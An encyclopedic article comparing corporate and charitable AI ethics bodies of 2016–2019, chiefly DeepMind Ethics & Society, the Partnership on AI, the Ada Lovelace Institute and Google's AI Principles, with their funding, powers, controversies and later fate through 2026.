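# DeepMind Ethics &amp; Society compared with other AI ethics bodies of 2016–2019

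## DeepMind Ethics &amp; Society and the companies' turn to AI ethics

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) company, opened a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society in October 2017 to study how AI affects society and to help the company's technologists put ethics into practice. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and by 2017 both belonged to the holding company Alphabet. The unit was one of several ethics bodies that AI companies, and in one case a charitable foundation, set up between 2016 and 2019. An ethics body may be a committee, a research unit, an association or an institute. The term also covers a set of written principles together with the people who apply them.

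These bodies appeared when they did partly because AI had started to work. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go, and hospitals, courts and employers were adopting software that learns from data. Evidence of harm was emerging too. The journalist Julia Angwin had published a study of racism in the algorithms used by American courts, and economists were arguing about how many jobs automation would remove. IBTimes UK, covering the launch of DeepMind's unit, recalled that more than 100 technology leaders, including DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, had just written to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017), a news report from the same week, described the unit as the technology sector's latest effort to ease fears that AI would slip out of human control.

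Self-regulation means that companies set and enforce their own rules, which have no legal force. Ethics washing means using the language or institutions of ethics to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which one a company is doing, since both begin with a blog post, a list of principles and the involvement of well-known people.

The main ethics bodies of the period, with DeepMind's earlier board, were these:

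- **2014:** Google agreed to an ethics and safety board for DeepMind as part of its purchase of the company.
- **September 2016:** DeepMind, Google and four other technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, an association for shared work on the effects of AI.
- **2017:** Microsoft set up Aether, an internal committee that advises its senior leadership.
- **October 2017:** DeepMind opened DeepMind Ethics & Society.
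- **March 2018:** The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, announced the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute on data and AI.
- **June 2018:** Google published its AI Principles.
- **March 2019:** Google announced an outside advisory council, ATEAC, and dissolved it in early April.

These bodies were very different, but they can be compared by asking who paid for each one, who sat on it, what it could stop, what it had to publish and what became of it. What a body could stop probably matters most for telling self-regulation from ethics washing, because a body that can hold up a product has some effect on conduct whatever its motives, while one that can only advise depends on somebody listening. Company announcements also tend to be vaguest on this point.

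### The design of the unit

The unit's co-leads, Sean Legassick and Verity Harding, announced it on 3 October 2017. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017), they said it aimed to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society "anticipate and direct ..." so that everyone benefits. The first aim concerned DeepMind's engineers, and the second concerned governments and the public. Most of the detail in the launch material, on research, grants and public discussion, related to the second aim. Legassick and Harding also wrote that all AI applications should stay under meaningful human control and serve socially beneficial purposes. This premise bears on the company's own conduct, but they treated what it requires in practice as a question for research.

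Five principles were to guide the work, and DeepMind drew them up with the unit's outside advisers, other academics and civil society groups. Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* and TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) both set them out:

- **Social benefit:** people should develop AI in ways that serve the global social and environmental good.
- **Rigorous and evidence-based:** the research should meet academic standards, including when it examines the problems that AI poses.
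- **Transparent and open:** the unit should be open about its work, including its funding arrangements.
- **Diverse and interdisciplinary:** the research should draw on many voices and fields.
- **Collaborative and inclusive:** public opinion should have a place in the work.

These are mainly principles for doing research. All but the first would suit a university department about as well as a company. None specifies a product or use of AI that DeepMind would refuse.

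The research fell under six themes: privacy, transparency and fairness; economic impact, including inclusion and equality; governance and accountability; managing AI risk, which covered misuse and unintended consequences; AI morality and values; and the use of AI to address the world's complex problems. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* also listed "autonomous killing machines" among the topics.

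DeepMind, and ultimately Alphabet, paid for the unit. The journalist Natasha Lomas objected to this at once in TechCrunch. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) relayed her point that a company hoping to profit from AI was funding research into whether AI is being built and used well, and had not explained how it would keep that research impartial. DeepMind's answer, so far as it had one, was to rely on the outside advisers and on openness about results.

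The unit launched with eight full-time staff, and DeepMind planned to expand it to about 25 within a year. Quartz called the eight researchers, while BrainStation's *DeepMind's New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics* called them technologists. The unit also had partnerships with nine research institutions, including the AI Now Institute at New York University and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge.

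Six outside fellows advised the staff. A summary of the New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) names them all:

- Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for work on existential risk from AI
- Diane Coyle, an economist then at the University of Manchester
- Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton who also works on public affairs
- Christiana Figueres, a diplomat and climate change expert
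- James Manyika, of the consulting firm McKinsey
- Jeffrey Sachs, an economist and adviser to the United Nations

The fellows were unpaid and, according to Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit* (2017), signed no non-disclosure agreements. Both facts support their independence, because an unpaid adviser has less to lose by criticising the company, and one who has signed no such agreement can criticise it publicly. But this freedom is most useful to advisers who know what the company is doing internally, and DeepMind did not promise the fellows access to unreleased systems or commercial plans. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence*, highlighted DeepMind's statement that the fellows would "help provide oversight". None of the launch coverage explains what they would oversee or what would happen if they disapproved.

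The commitments on publication were firmer. DeepMind publicly promised that the unit would put all its research online in full, with the first papers due in early 2018, and would disclose whom it funded, though not always how much. This was self-regulation, since DeepMind could have dropped these promises without breaking any law. It still promised much more for this unit than for its other ethics group.

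### Power over products, and the confidential board

No published account shows that DeepMind Ethics & Society had any power over DeepMind's products. It could publish, fund and advise, but nothing suggests that it could delay a release, turn down a customer or make a research team answer its questions. Quartz wrote at the time that there was "no indication" that the group would examine DeepMind's own work.

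That last judgement may have been too harsh. SiliconANGLE (2017) expected the unit to write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's work, and thought an in-house team might steer the company away from misusing its technology. DeepMind later wrote, on its undated page *We want AI to benefit the world*, that its ethicists and policy researchers worked closely with its AI research team to understand the effects of technical advances and find ways to reduce risk. If that is accurate, the unit's aim of influencing DeepMind's own work had some substance. But this is the company's own description, and it gives no example of a project that changed as a result. The researchers could also have worked closely with the ethicists and still ignored their advice.

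The confidential ethics and safety board that Google agreed to when it bought DeepMind was separate from DeepMind Ethics & Society. Silicon Republic, following The Guardian, reported that the board first met in early 2016, two years after the purchase, and that its members and what they discussed remained unknown. Lomas argued that DeepMind should publish the names or at least explain why it would not. Quartz reported that Suleyman told Wired UK, on the day the new unit's launch made news, that the board concentrated on artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He placed such a system 10 to 30 years away.

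DeepMind's public ethics group had no known authority, and nobody outside could assess the authority of its secret one. Suleyman said the secret group was looking decades ahead. Neither group had a clear duty to review what the company was selling or testing in 2017. DeepMind also had a panel of nine outside reviewers for health care, where it had already got into trouble.

### The Royal Free case

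In 2015 DeepMind began work with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in London, on an app called Streams. The app automatically checks patients' test results and sends an alert to a clinician's phone when the results suggest acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill if nobody notices it in time. DeepMind needed patient data to test the app. According to Inside Privacy, a blog on data protection law, the trust signed an agreement with Google UK Limited on 30 September 2015 under which DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records contained identifying information and covered patients treated in the previous five years.

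Most of those patients did not know about the arrangement, which New Scientist revealed in 2016. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, investigated for a year and ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. It required the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practice. In *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit*, the ICO has since said that the trust shared vast amounts of sensitive health information without people's knowledge or consent and gave them no chance to opt out.

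The ruling was against the hospital trust. In data protection law, the "controller" decides what happens to personal data and carries most of the legal responsibility, while a "processor" handles the data on the controller's instructions. The ICO accepted that DeepMind had been only a processor. Suleyman and King (2017) emphasised this in DeepMind's reply of 3 July 2017, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, and added that the regulator had raised no issue about the safety or security of the data. They also wrote that DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the health service and of the rules on patient data, and had failed to publicise the work when it began. They said DeepMind had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians when it should also have answered to patients and the public: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

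Suleyman and King wrote that DeepMind had replaced the 2015 agreement with a fuller contract, that it now published its contracts with other NHS trusts, and that its nine independent reviewers were about to report on their first year. They also wrote that DeepMind had invited the reviewers long before any regulatory or media criticism. That may well be right, since Quartz dates the panel to February 2016. But the data agreement was already several months old by then, so the panel could not have questioned it before it took effect.

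DeepMind Ethics & Society opened exactly three months after that apology, and many critics suspected that DeepMind was trying to regain a reputation for ethics that it had partly lost. The timing is equally consistent with a kinder explanation, that DeepMind had learned from a failure and wanted to employ people to think about ethics. The unit's design is a stronger ground for criticism. The Royal Free case involved a contract, the legal basis for using data and a failure to tell patients. A research group that studied privacy in general, with no duty to read DeepMind's contracts, would not obviously have caught any of these problems, whereas the health reviewers had a brief much closer to them.

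In 2018 DeepMind's founders announced that Google would take control of Streams. MIT Technology Review noted that DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share data with its parent company, and said it seemed to be weakening that commitment. Whatever the legal position, the decision showed that a subsidiary's assurances may not hold when its owner reorganises, and DeepMind Ethics & Society relied on similar assurances.

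### What the unit did, and how it ended

The best record of the unit's activity is DeepMind's own page on safety and ethics. DeepMind wrote there that it had supported partners including the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the RSA, a charity concerned with social questions, in running public discussions and citizens' juries on AI ethics. In a citizens' jury, a small group of members of the public hears evidence over several sessions and then gives a considered view, so supporting these juries was a fairly serious attempt to follow the fifth principle. DeepMind also wrote that it had given unrestricted grants to several universities working on AI ethics. Recipients can spend such grants as they see fit, which limits the donor's influence over particular findings, although they still have an interest in winning another grant. The page does not name the universities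 or give the amounts.

In the same passage, DeepMind mentioned that it had helped found the Partnership on AI. That happened in 2016, a year before the unit existed, so the unit can hardly take credit for it.

Research output is harder to judge. The unit had promised to publish everything, but DeepMind's page doesn't list the unit's papers, and DeepMind's ethicists also worked with the company's other researchers. Anyone checking whether the unit kept its promise would first have to work out which papers were its own.

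The unit's end is even harder to trace. Suleyman, who had spoken for it in the press when it opened, went on leave from DeepMind in August 2019 and moved to Google at the end of that year. No public evidence connects his departure to the unit's decline. In early September 2019, while he was on leave, DeepMind (2019) still recommended DeepMind Ethics & Society to its podcast listeners as a place to learn more. Harding has since described the team she founded at DeepMind as "Policy and Partnerships". The unit may have changed its name or merged into something larger, or she may just prefer a broader description of her old job.

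An undated job advertisement, DeepMind's *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society*, offered a post advising the company's life sciences researchers and making "evidence-based recommendations" to guide their work. The unit's name therefore seems to have survived for a time as the label of an internal team, with a more practical role than the launch material described. An entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), marks the project as "put to rest" but gives no date or reason. It also dates the unit's founding to 2018, a year late, so it is weak evidence even that the unit closed.

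DeepMind does not appear to have announced the unit's closure, and the unit left no public account of it, although transparency was its third principle. Its people and functions probably moved to other teams some time after September 2019 and the name fell out of use, but this is a guess based on fragmentary evidence.

### The transfer of the AI responsibility team in 2026

The question of where to place ethics staff arose again at DeepMind in 2026. In April 2024, Google had announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled."

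In August 2026, news reports described a move in the opposite direction, out of DeepMind. Early that month, Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported a wider change in Google's AI leadership. At the end of the month, Blueprint for Free Speech, in *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Google would move DeepMind's "AI responsibility" team to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gave the team's size as roughly 90 people and the date of the move as early September. None of these reports connects the team with DeepMind Ethics & Society or with the staff who had arrived in 2024.

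The team's work was more technical than anything in the 2017 launch material. Its members tested AI models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. In an internal email and message board discussions seen by The Wall Street Journal, some of them objected to the transfer. They feared that it would make their research less independent and threats harder to detect. They also expected that they would no longer see what the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, were doing, and so might not know which questions to ask. Some were worried enough to request a move to research teams that would stay in DeepMind, but Google refused.

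Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It told the Wall Street Journal that many teams across the company work on safety and responsibility, and that grouping the responsibility teams would give them more influence over how safe its models and products are. This addresses a worry about scattered effort, but the staff had complained about distance from the people who build Gemini, a concern that Google's own reasoning in 2024 had supported.

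## The Partnership on AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute

A company can move, rename or close an ethics body that it owns. The Partnership on AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute were less exposed to this risk because neither belonged to a single company. They differed mainly in their initial funding, which came from technology companies for the Partnership and from a British charity for the institute.

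### The founding of the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016, and DeepMind took part alongside its parent company. The interim co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote that AI needed "new models of open collaboration and accountability". In *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, Parloff (2016) thought the companies also wanted to calm public fears about AI.

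The founders planned a board of ten, with one seat for each of the five companies and five for people from universities and non-profits. Google's first representative came from DeepMind. Apple then joined, and the board started work with six members from each side. The bylaws still require an equal split, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, and Google and DeepMind take turns in the seat they share. The equal split prevents either side from outvoting the other.

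Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* reported that the founding companies had promised several years of funding without disclosing the amount. Horvitz nevertheless told Xconomy that the organisation would be "fiercely independent". Some of its rules support that claim. Companies' main contributions go towards general running costs, so a company cannot use them to buy a particular study. The directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude. In VentureBeat's 2019 interview *Partnership on AI's Terah Lyons talks ethics washing, moonshots, and power*, the Partnership's first executive director said that companies could not veto work on the grounds that it might make them look bad. Companies could still stop funding the Partnership if they disliked its work.

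The Partnership had no power to bind its members. Its account of its own governance includes no right to inspect their products, delay a release or make them follow a recommendation. Lyons hoped that organisations would feel compelled to apply standards they had helped to write. Under this form of group self-regulation, a member that ignored a standard risked little more than embarrassment in front of the others.

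DeepMind opened DeepMind Ethics & Society a year later, although it was already part of this joint body. Legassick and Harding justified the new unit by writing that technologists "must take responsibility for the ethical and social impact of their work". Joining an association does not obviously fulfil that responsibility. Companies would presumably also have been reluctant to discuss unreleased work in front of their competitors, whereas an in-house unit could, at least in principle, have seen DeepMind's unreleased work.

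The Partnership was slow to produce anything. By May 2017 it had recruited some serious critics of the industry, and its members included Human Rights Watch, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the research institute Data & Society. When Data & Society joined, it listed seven planned themes, among them safety-critical AI and the effects of AI on work. But Quartz complained that October that the Partnership had done little since May except retweet its board members. Lyons said in 2019 that six fierce competitors had first had to agree on a memorandum of understanding, and that the organisation had "barely been operational for a year". This explains the delay reasonably well, but it also suggests that the same companies would find it hard to agree on anything that cost them money.

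### Bail algorithms and facial recognition

At the launch, the founders said that the Partnership did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership, later argued in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) that it had still tried to influence legislation. Ochigame described a dispute over a California bill to abolish cash bail and expand courts' use of risk assessment tools, software that scores defendants to help decide whether they should stay in jail until trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement about the bill for the state's Judicial Council, and wrote that there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame accepted that this might not legally count as lobbying.

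Ochigame and three colleagues opposed the tools outright. They objected that the draft statement presented bias as a technical fault that better data could fix, and that the ACLU's and MIT's membership made this position look more respectable than it was. One of them wrote that no non-profit had "any power in PAI". They urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to leave the Partnership. Ito privately complained that the Partnership would "water down" the lab's objections, but the lab stayed and was still a partner in 2025.

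Ochigame also described a January 2019 meeting at which Ito and Suleyman talked about how AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing" and said they had begun with better intentions. This would be a remarkable admission from a founding co-chair, but the account rests largely on the recollection of one strong critic, supported by a message in which Ito used similar words. Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

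In its final statement, the Partnership did add the caveat that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession". The analysis that the Partnership released in April 2019 sounds considerably tougher in VentureBeat's description, according to which the Partnership warned that the tools were not ready to replace cash bail and called for courts to suspend their use. In 2020 the Partnership also argued against PATTERN, a tool the US Bureau of Prisons was using to choose prisoners for early release during the pandemic.

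Ochigame's explanation was that the big companies lost no business by opposing these tools, since none of them sold any. But Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM all worked in the facial recognition market. In 2020 the Partnership published educational material about facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Two cases cannot prove that commercial interests decided what the Partnership would oppose, but these are what one would expect if Ochigame was right.

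### Access Now's resignation

The digital rights organisation Access Now joined the Partnership in 2019. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and warned that ethics was not enough without binding safeguards. It resigned in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership's publications could never match its positions.

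The disagreement over a ban was probably unavoidable, since the Partnership's members included both sellers of facial recognition and campaigners against it. The complaint about influence was more damaging, because the Partnership had no authority over companies and could justify its existence only by persuading them to change their behaviour. A member that had watched it for a year had seen no sign that it was doing so.

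Lyons replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said membership had already led companies to make some "incremental choices", such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a competition, overseen by the Partnership, to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI). She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

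Her reply was weak, because a company can enter a competition without changing its products, and outsiders could not check the influence she claimed on companies she would not name. In 2016 the Partnership's founders had wanted it to deliberate in public, but VentureBeat added that it rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper, though it published its full list of members.

### Guidance on synthetic media

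Lyons left in January 2021, and Rebecca Finlay took over, at first in an acting role. Lyons and Horvitz announced the change in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*. The Partnership's best-documented success under Finlay was the Synthetic Media Framework, which it launched in 2023 with the support of ten organisations. The framework is a set of voluntary practices for organisations that make or distribute AI-generated images, video and sound. According to *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership's timeline of its first ten years, 16 organisations had reported by 2024 on how they were applying the framework, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and the BBC. The number later reached 18, and the last case studies included one from Google.

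These reports are better evidence than anything Lyons could offer in 2020, because each comes from a named organisation and describes what it did. But the organisations wrote about themselves, and all of them had already chosen to support the framework. The case studies cannot show how often supporters ignored the guidance, or whether they would have done the same things without it.

In 2021 the Partnership on AI published recommendations on data enrichment, the human work of labelling and checking the data that AI systems learn from. DeepMind adopted them in 2022, according to the Partnership's timeline. Among the ethics bodies that DeepMind set up or joined between 2016 and 2019, this is the clearest known case of one affecting its practice.

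### The Partnership in 2025 and 2026

The Partnership is still small beside the companies it advises. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) lists 28 employees, revenue of $9.0 million and spending of $8.4 million for 2024, after a deficit of about $1.5 million in 2023. American charities must make these returns public, so outsiders can learn far more about its finances than they could about those of DeepMind Ethics & Society.

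The Partnership on AI received 53% of its 2025 revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy (*PAI annual report 2025*, 2026). It depends much less on industry than it did when its founders funded it, but it would still lose about half its revenue if companies withdrew. In May 2026 it received another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders (Partnership on AI, 2026).

The Partnership on AI had well over 100 partners in 2025. They included Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. The Partnership reported that in October 2025 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, joined its board and Francesca Rossi of IBM, a founding director, left. In December it set up an advisory panel of experts, the SAIGE Council, which it described as supporting its "excellence and independence".

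The Partnership's work has moved closer to government. It dates its entry into "the policy sphere" to 2023, and in 2025 it helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Advising on the code goes well beyond the modest role that the founders described in 2016, though it is not necessarily lobbying. Also in 2025, the Partnership published work on detecting failures in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

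For its tenth anniversary in 2026, the Partnership announced a public tracker, in which organisations will report their actions and results, and an annual report on whether those actions are working. It said responsible AI needs "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". Access Now had made a similar point six years earlier. The tracker will depend on what organisations choose to submit, so the annual report will be more useful than the tracker if it includes failures.

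### The founding of the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation announced the Ada Lovelace Institute in March 2018 and committed £5 million to it over five years. Earlier that month, the press had revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data, and a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian for the first time. The foundation wanted people to discuss such risks before something went wrong. It gave the institute three tasks: to bring different groups together to discuss the ethics of data and AI, to build evidence about how these technologies affect society, and to promote practices that deserve public trust. The institute was meant to complement regulators. Like the Partnership, it had no power to stop a product.

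Four of the founding partners were learned societies or research institutes: the British Academy, the Royal Society, the Royal Statistical Society and the Alan Turing Institute. The others were the Wellcome Trust, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, techUK and a part of the Omidyar Network that later became Luminate. Only techUK, a trade association for technology companies, represented industry.

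DeepMind was not a founding partner of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the institute's *Our funders* does not list it. Additional money has come from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and Luminate. Luminate's money comes from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, so the institute has benefited from a technology fortune, though not from a technology company.

Sir Alan Wilson, who ran the Alan Turing Institute, became executive chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute in September 2018 (Computer Weekly, *Ada Lovelace Institute gets board to drive AI research for social good*). The first four board members were the social entrepreneur Alix Dunn, the political scientist Helen Margetts, the philosopher Huw Price and Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society (Nuffield Foundation, *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute*). A data scientist, a consumer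 economist, a journalist and a police officer followed (Nuffield Foundation, *Four new board members appointed to Ada Lovelace Institute*). None of the eight came from a large AI company, but Price was indirectly connected with DeepMind as academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institution that worked with DeepMind Ethics & Society.

### Company money and a DeepMind director

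The Ada Lovelace Institute takes no money from the private sector. In *How we work with industry*, it also rules out private consultancy and non-disclosure agreements and promises always to publish its results, though it may keep participants anonymous. Somewhat confusingly, it also invites companies to approach it about "commissioning" research into a policy, practice or product. Since it takes no private funding, this presumably means that a company may suggest a study but not pay for it.

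The rule covers money but not appointments to the institute's oversight board. In 2023 or 2024 the foundation appointed Shakir Mohamed, a research director at Google DeepMind, to the board. The University of Edinburgh announcement *Centre for Technomoral Futures Director is new Ada Lovelace Institute Oversight Board member* named two others who joined at the same time, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and Ali Shah of the consulting firm Accenture.

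Several safeguards limit what a board member with an outside interest can do. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's recruitment notice, *Oversight Board*, the board answers to the Nuffield Foundation's trustees, who keep the final legal responsibility. Candidates must declare any conflicts of interest, which the institute examines. Members serve for three years, renewable once, and receive £3,000 a year. But they oversee the institute's work plan and suggest research questions, so a DeepMind employee on the board has some say in what the institute studies, which could include DeepMind. One member among many can be outvoted or asked to step aside, and the institute gains somebody who knows how a leading laboratory works. The appointment therefore seems defensible, provided the institute applies its conflict rules strictly.

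### The institute's criticism of industry

Criticism of existing approaches to AI ethics shaped the institute from the start. To inform its strategy, the Nuffield Foundation commissioned a review by Jess Whittlestone and four colleagues at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The centre described existing efforts in industry, government and universities as praiseworthy but "unsystematic and often vague". Much of the work consisted of lists of high-level principles. The reviewers wanted researchers to study the tensions that appear when people apply such principles to real cases. Neglecting such tensions would be a fair criticism of DeepMind Ethics & Society's five principles, which give no guidance on what to do when two of them conflict.

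The institute has since criticised the power of companies itself. In its *Strategy 2025* (2025), its director wrote of "deregulatory headwinds worldwide" and said that the stated interests of some of the largest economies were converging with those of "exceptionally powerful technology companies". The Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* lists the institute's objectives for 2025 to 2028, which include improving the incentives for managing AI risks and examining ways to redistribute power across society. The Partnership would find it hard to adopt the second of these. Lyons acknowledged in 2020 that the Partnership had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies.

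### Independence and access

The Ada Lovelace Institute was clearly more independent than the Partnership on AI. No company could punish it by withdrawing a grant or had a right to a seat on its board. Its *Strategy 2021* (2021) calls independence the institute's "defining quality". The institute depends heavily on one charity, the Nuffield Foundation, but the foundation does not sell AI.

The Partnership had better access to companies, whose senior people sat on its board and whose staff joined its working groups. Some companies also reported publicly on how they had used its guidance. The institute can invite companies to workshops and interviews, but they can refuse. Its ban on non-disclosure agreements protects its right to publish but probably keeps it from seeing unreleased systems, which companies seldom show to outsiders without one.

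The institute has mainly tried to influence public policy. In 2021 it concluded that it achieved more by intervening while policies were being developed than by trying to change them later, and its current plans focus on the public sector. This work could eventually lead to rules that bind companies, unlike the Partnership's voluntary guidance, but it depends on governments that the institute now sees as drawing closer to the industry.

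The institute is also one of the Partnership's partners. Only for-profit partners must make an annual contribution, so the institute can take part in the Partnership's discussions with DeepMind and the other companies while keeping its rule against taking their money.

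## Google's AI Principles and Microsoft's Aether committee

Google and Microsoft both helped found the Partnership on AI, which had no power to delay their products. But employees at each company reviewed some products and sales before they went ahead, and occasionally rejected them. Google's reviewers applied its published AI Principles, while Microsoft's applied criteria from Aether, its internal committee on AI ethics. Each company funded its own review and staffed it with employees, so neither review was as independent as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The reviewers could, however, see unreleased products and proposed deals, which outsiders almost never can.

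### Project Maven and the June 2018 principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse surveillance drone footage to help choose targets. Google's contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, but about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it. They petitioned chief executive Sundar Pichai in April 2018, and dozens of staff resigned the following month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google gave in and said it would not renew the contract. The AI Principles followed days later, on 7 June, according to Daily Sabah's *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2018). The data analysis company Palantir took over the Maven work.

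Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research, products and business decisions. It set seven objectives. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available only for uses that fit the other principles. Google also listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

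- **Harmful technologies:** those likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it.
- **Weapons:** these and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
- **Surveillance:** technologies that gather or use information in ways that violate internationally accepted norms.
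- **Unlawful purposes:** technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This list was much more specific than the five principles of DeepMind Ethics & Society, but it is unclear whether it would have excluded Maven. Software that picks out objects in video has many uses, and it is debatable whether its principal purpose is to injure people. Google also said it would continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. In judging a project, Google would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something specially for the customer, a distinction that became important in 2026.

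### How Google applied the principles

Google set up a Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to check projects against the principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024), a Wired article, gives the fullest account of it. The team had about 30 people under Jen Gennai, who had helped write the principles. It gave advice and sometimes blocked projects, including image generators and voice synthesis software that people could have used to make deepfakes. In 2023 it carried out more than 500 reviews, including one of the chatbot Bard. But most teams did not have to request a review, so those that expected a refusal could often avoid one, whereas every project had to undergo a privacy review.

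This team ranked below the Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide panel of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other businesses, had two ethics committees of its own. One, known internally as Lemonaid, had about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers who reviewed potential deals.

In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google Cloud for an AI system to help decide whom to lend money to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a share of it. According to *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report published by Euronews, the Lemonaid committee discussed the idea for weeks and in October voted unanimously against it. Its members concluded that a system trained on past lending would risk repeating past discrimination against people of colour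 and other marginalised groups. They also decided to turn down every deal about creditworthiness until researchers had made progress on the problem, and told the sales team.

This was a veto over a product that Google wanted to sell, and an advisory committee could not have exercised it. But the evidence comes from Google's own ethics managers, who had an interest in showing that the system worked. They told Reuters about the case afterward, without naming the customer, and Google had no duty to disclose it.

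The Responsible Innovation team lost some of its independence over time. In 2022 Google moved it into the compliance unit of its global affairs division, and some members feared they would protect Google more than its users. Gennai left her post in January 2024. Google then transferred 90% of the staff to its trust and safety team, which fights abuse of Google's services, and left the rest in place. A spokesperson told Dave that this put the work at the centre of the company's product reviews, but declined to explain how reviews under the principles would continue.

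### ATEAC

All of these reviewers worked for Google. In late March 2019 the company tried to add outsiders by announcing the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which was to advise it on difficult questions arising under the principles. The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

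James's appointment set off most of the protest, because critics regarded her views as hostile to transgender people, gay people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council in early April, little more than a week after announcing it. Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* reported insiders' complaints that Google had formed the council without consulting many of its own experts. The company ended up antagonising people of many different political views.

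ATEAC collapsed before it could advise on anything, so nobody can say whether Google would have listened to it. It was purely advisory and could hardly have blocked a product the way Lemonaid did. Its collapse mattered mainly because it left Google's employees and executives in sole control of the principles.

### The 2025 rewriting

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles with three broad commitments, to bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included its pledges on weapons and surveillance. The two executives who signed the announcement were Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, and James Manyika, who had been an outside fellow of DeepMind Ethics & Society in 2017.

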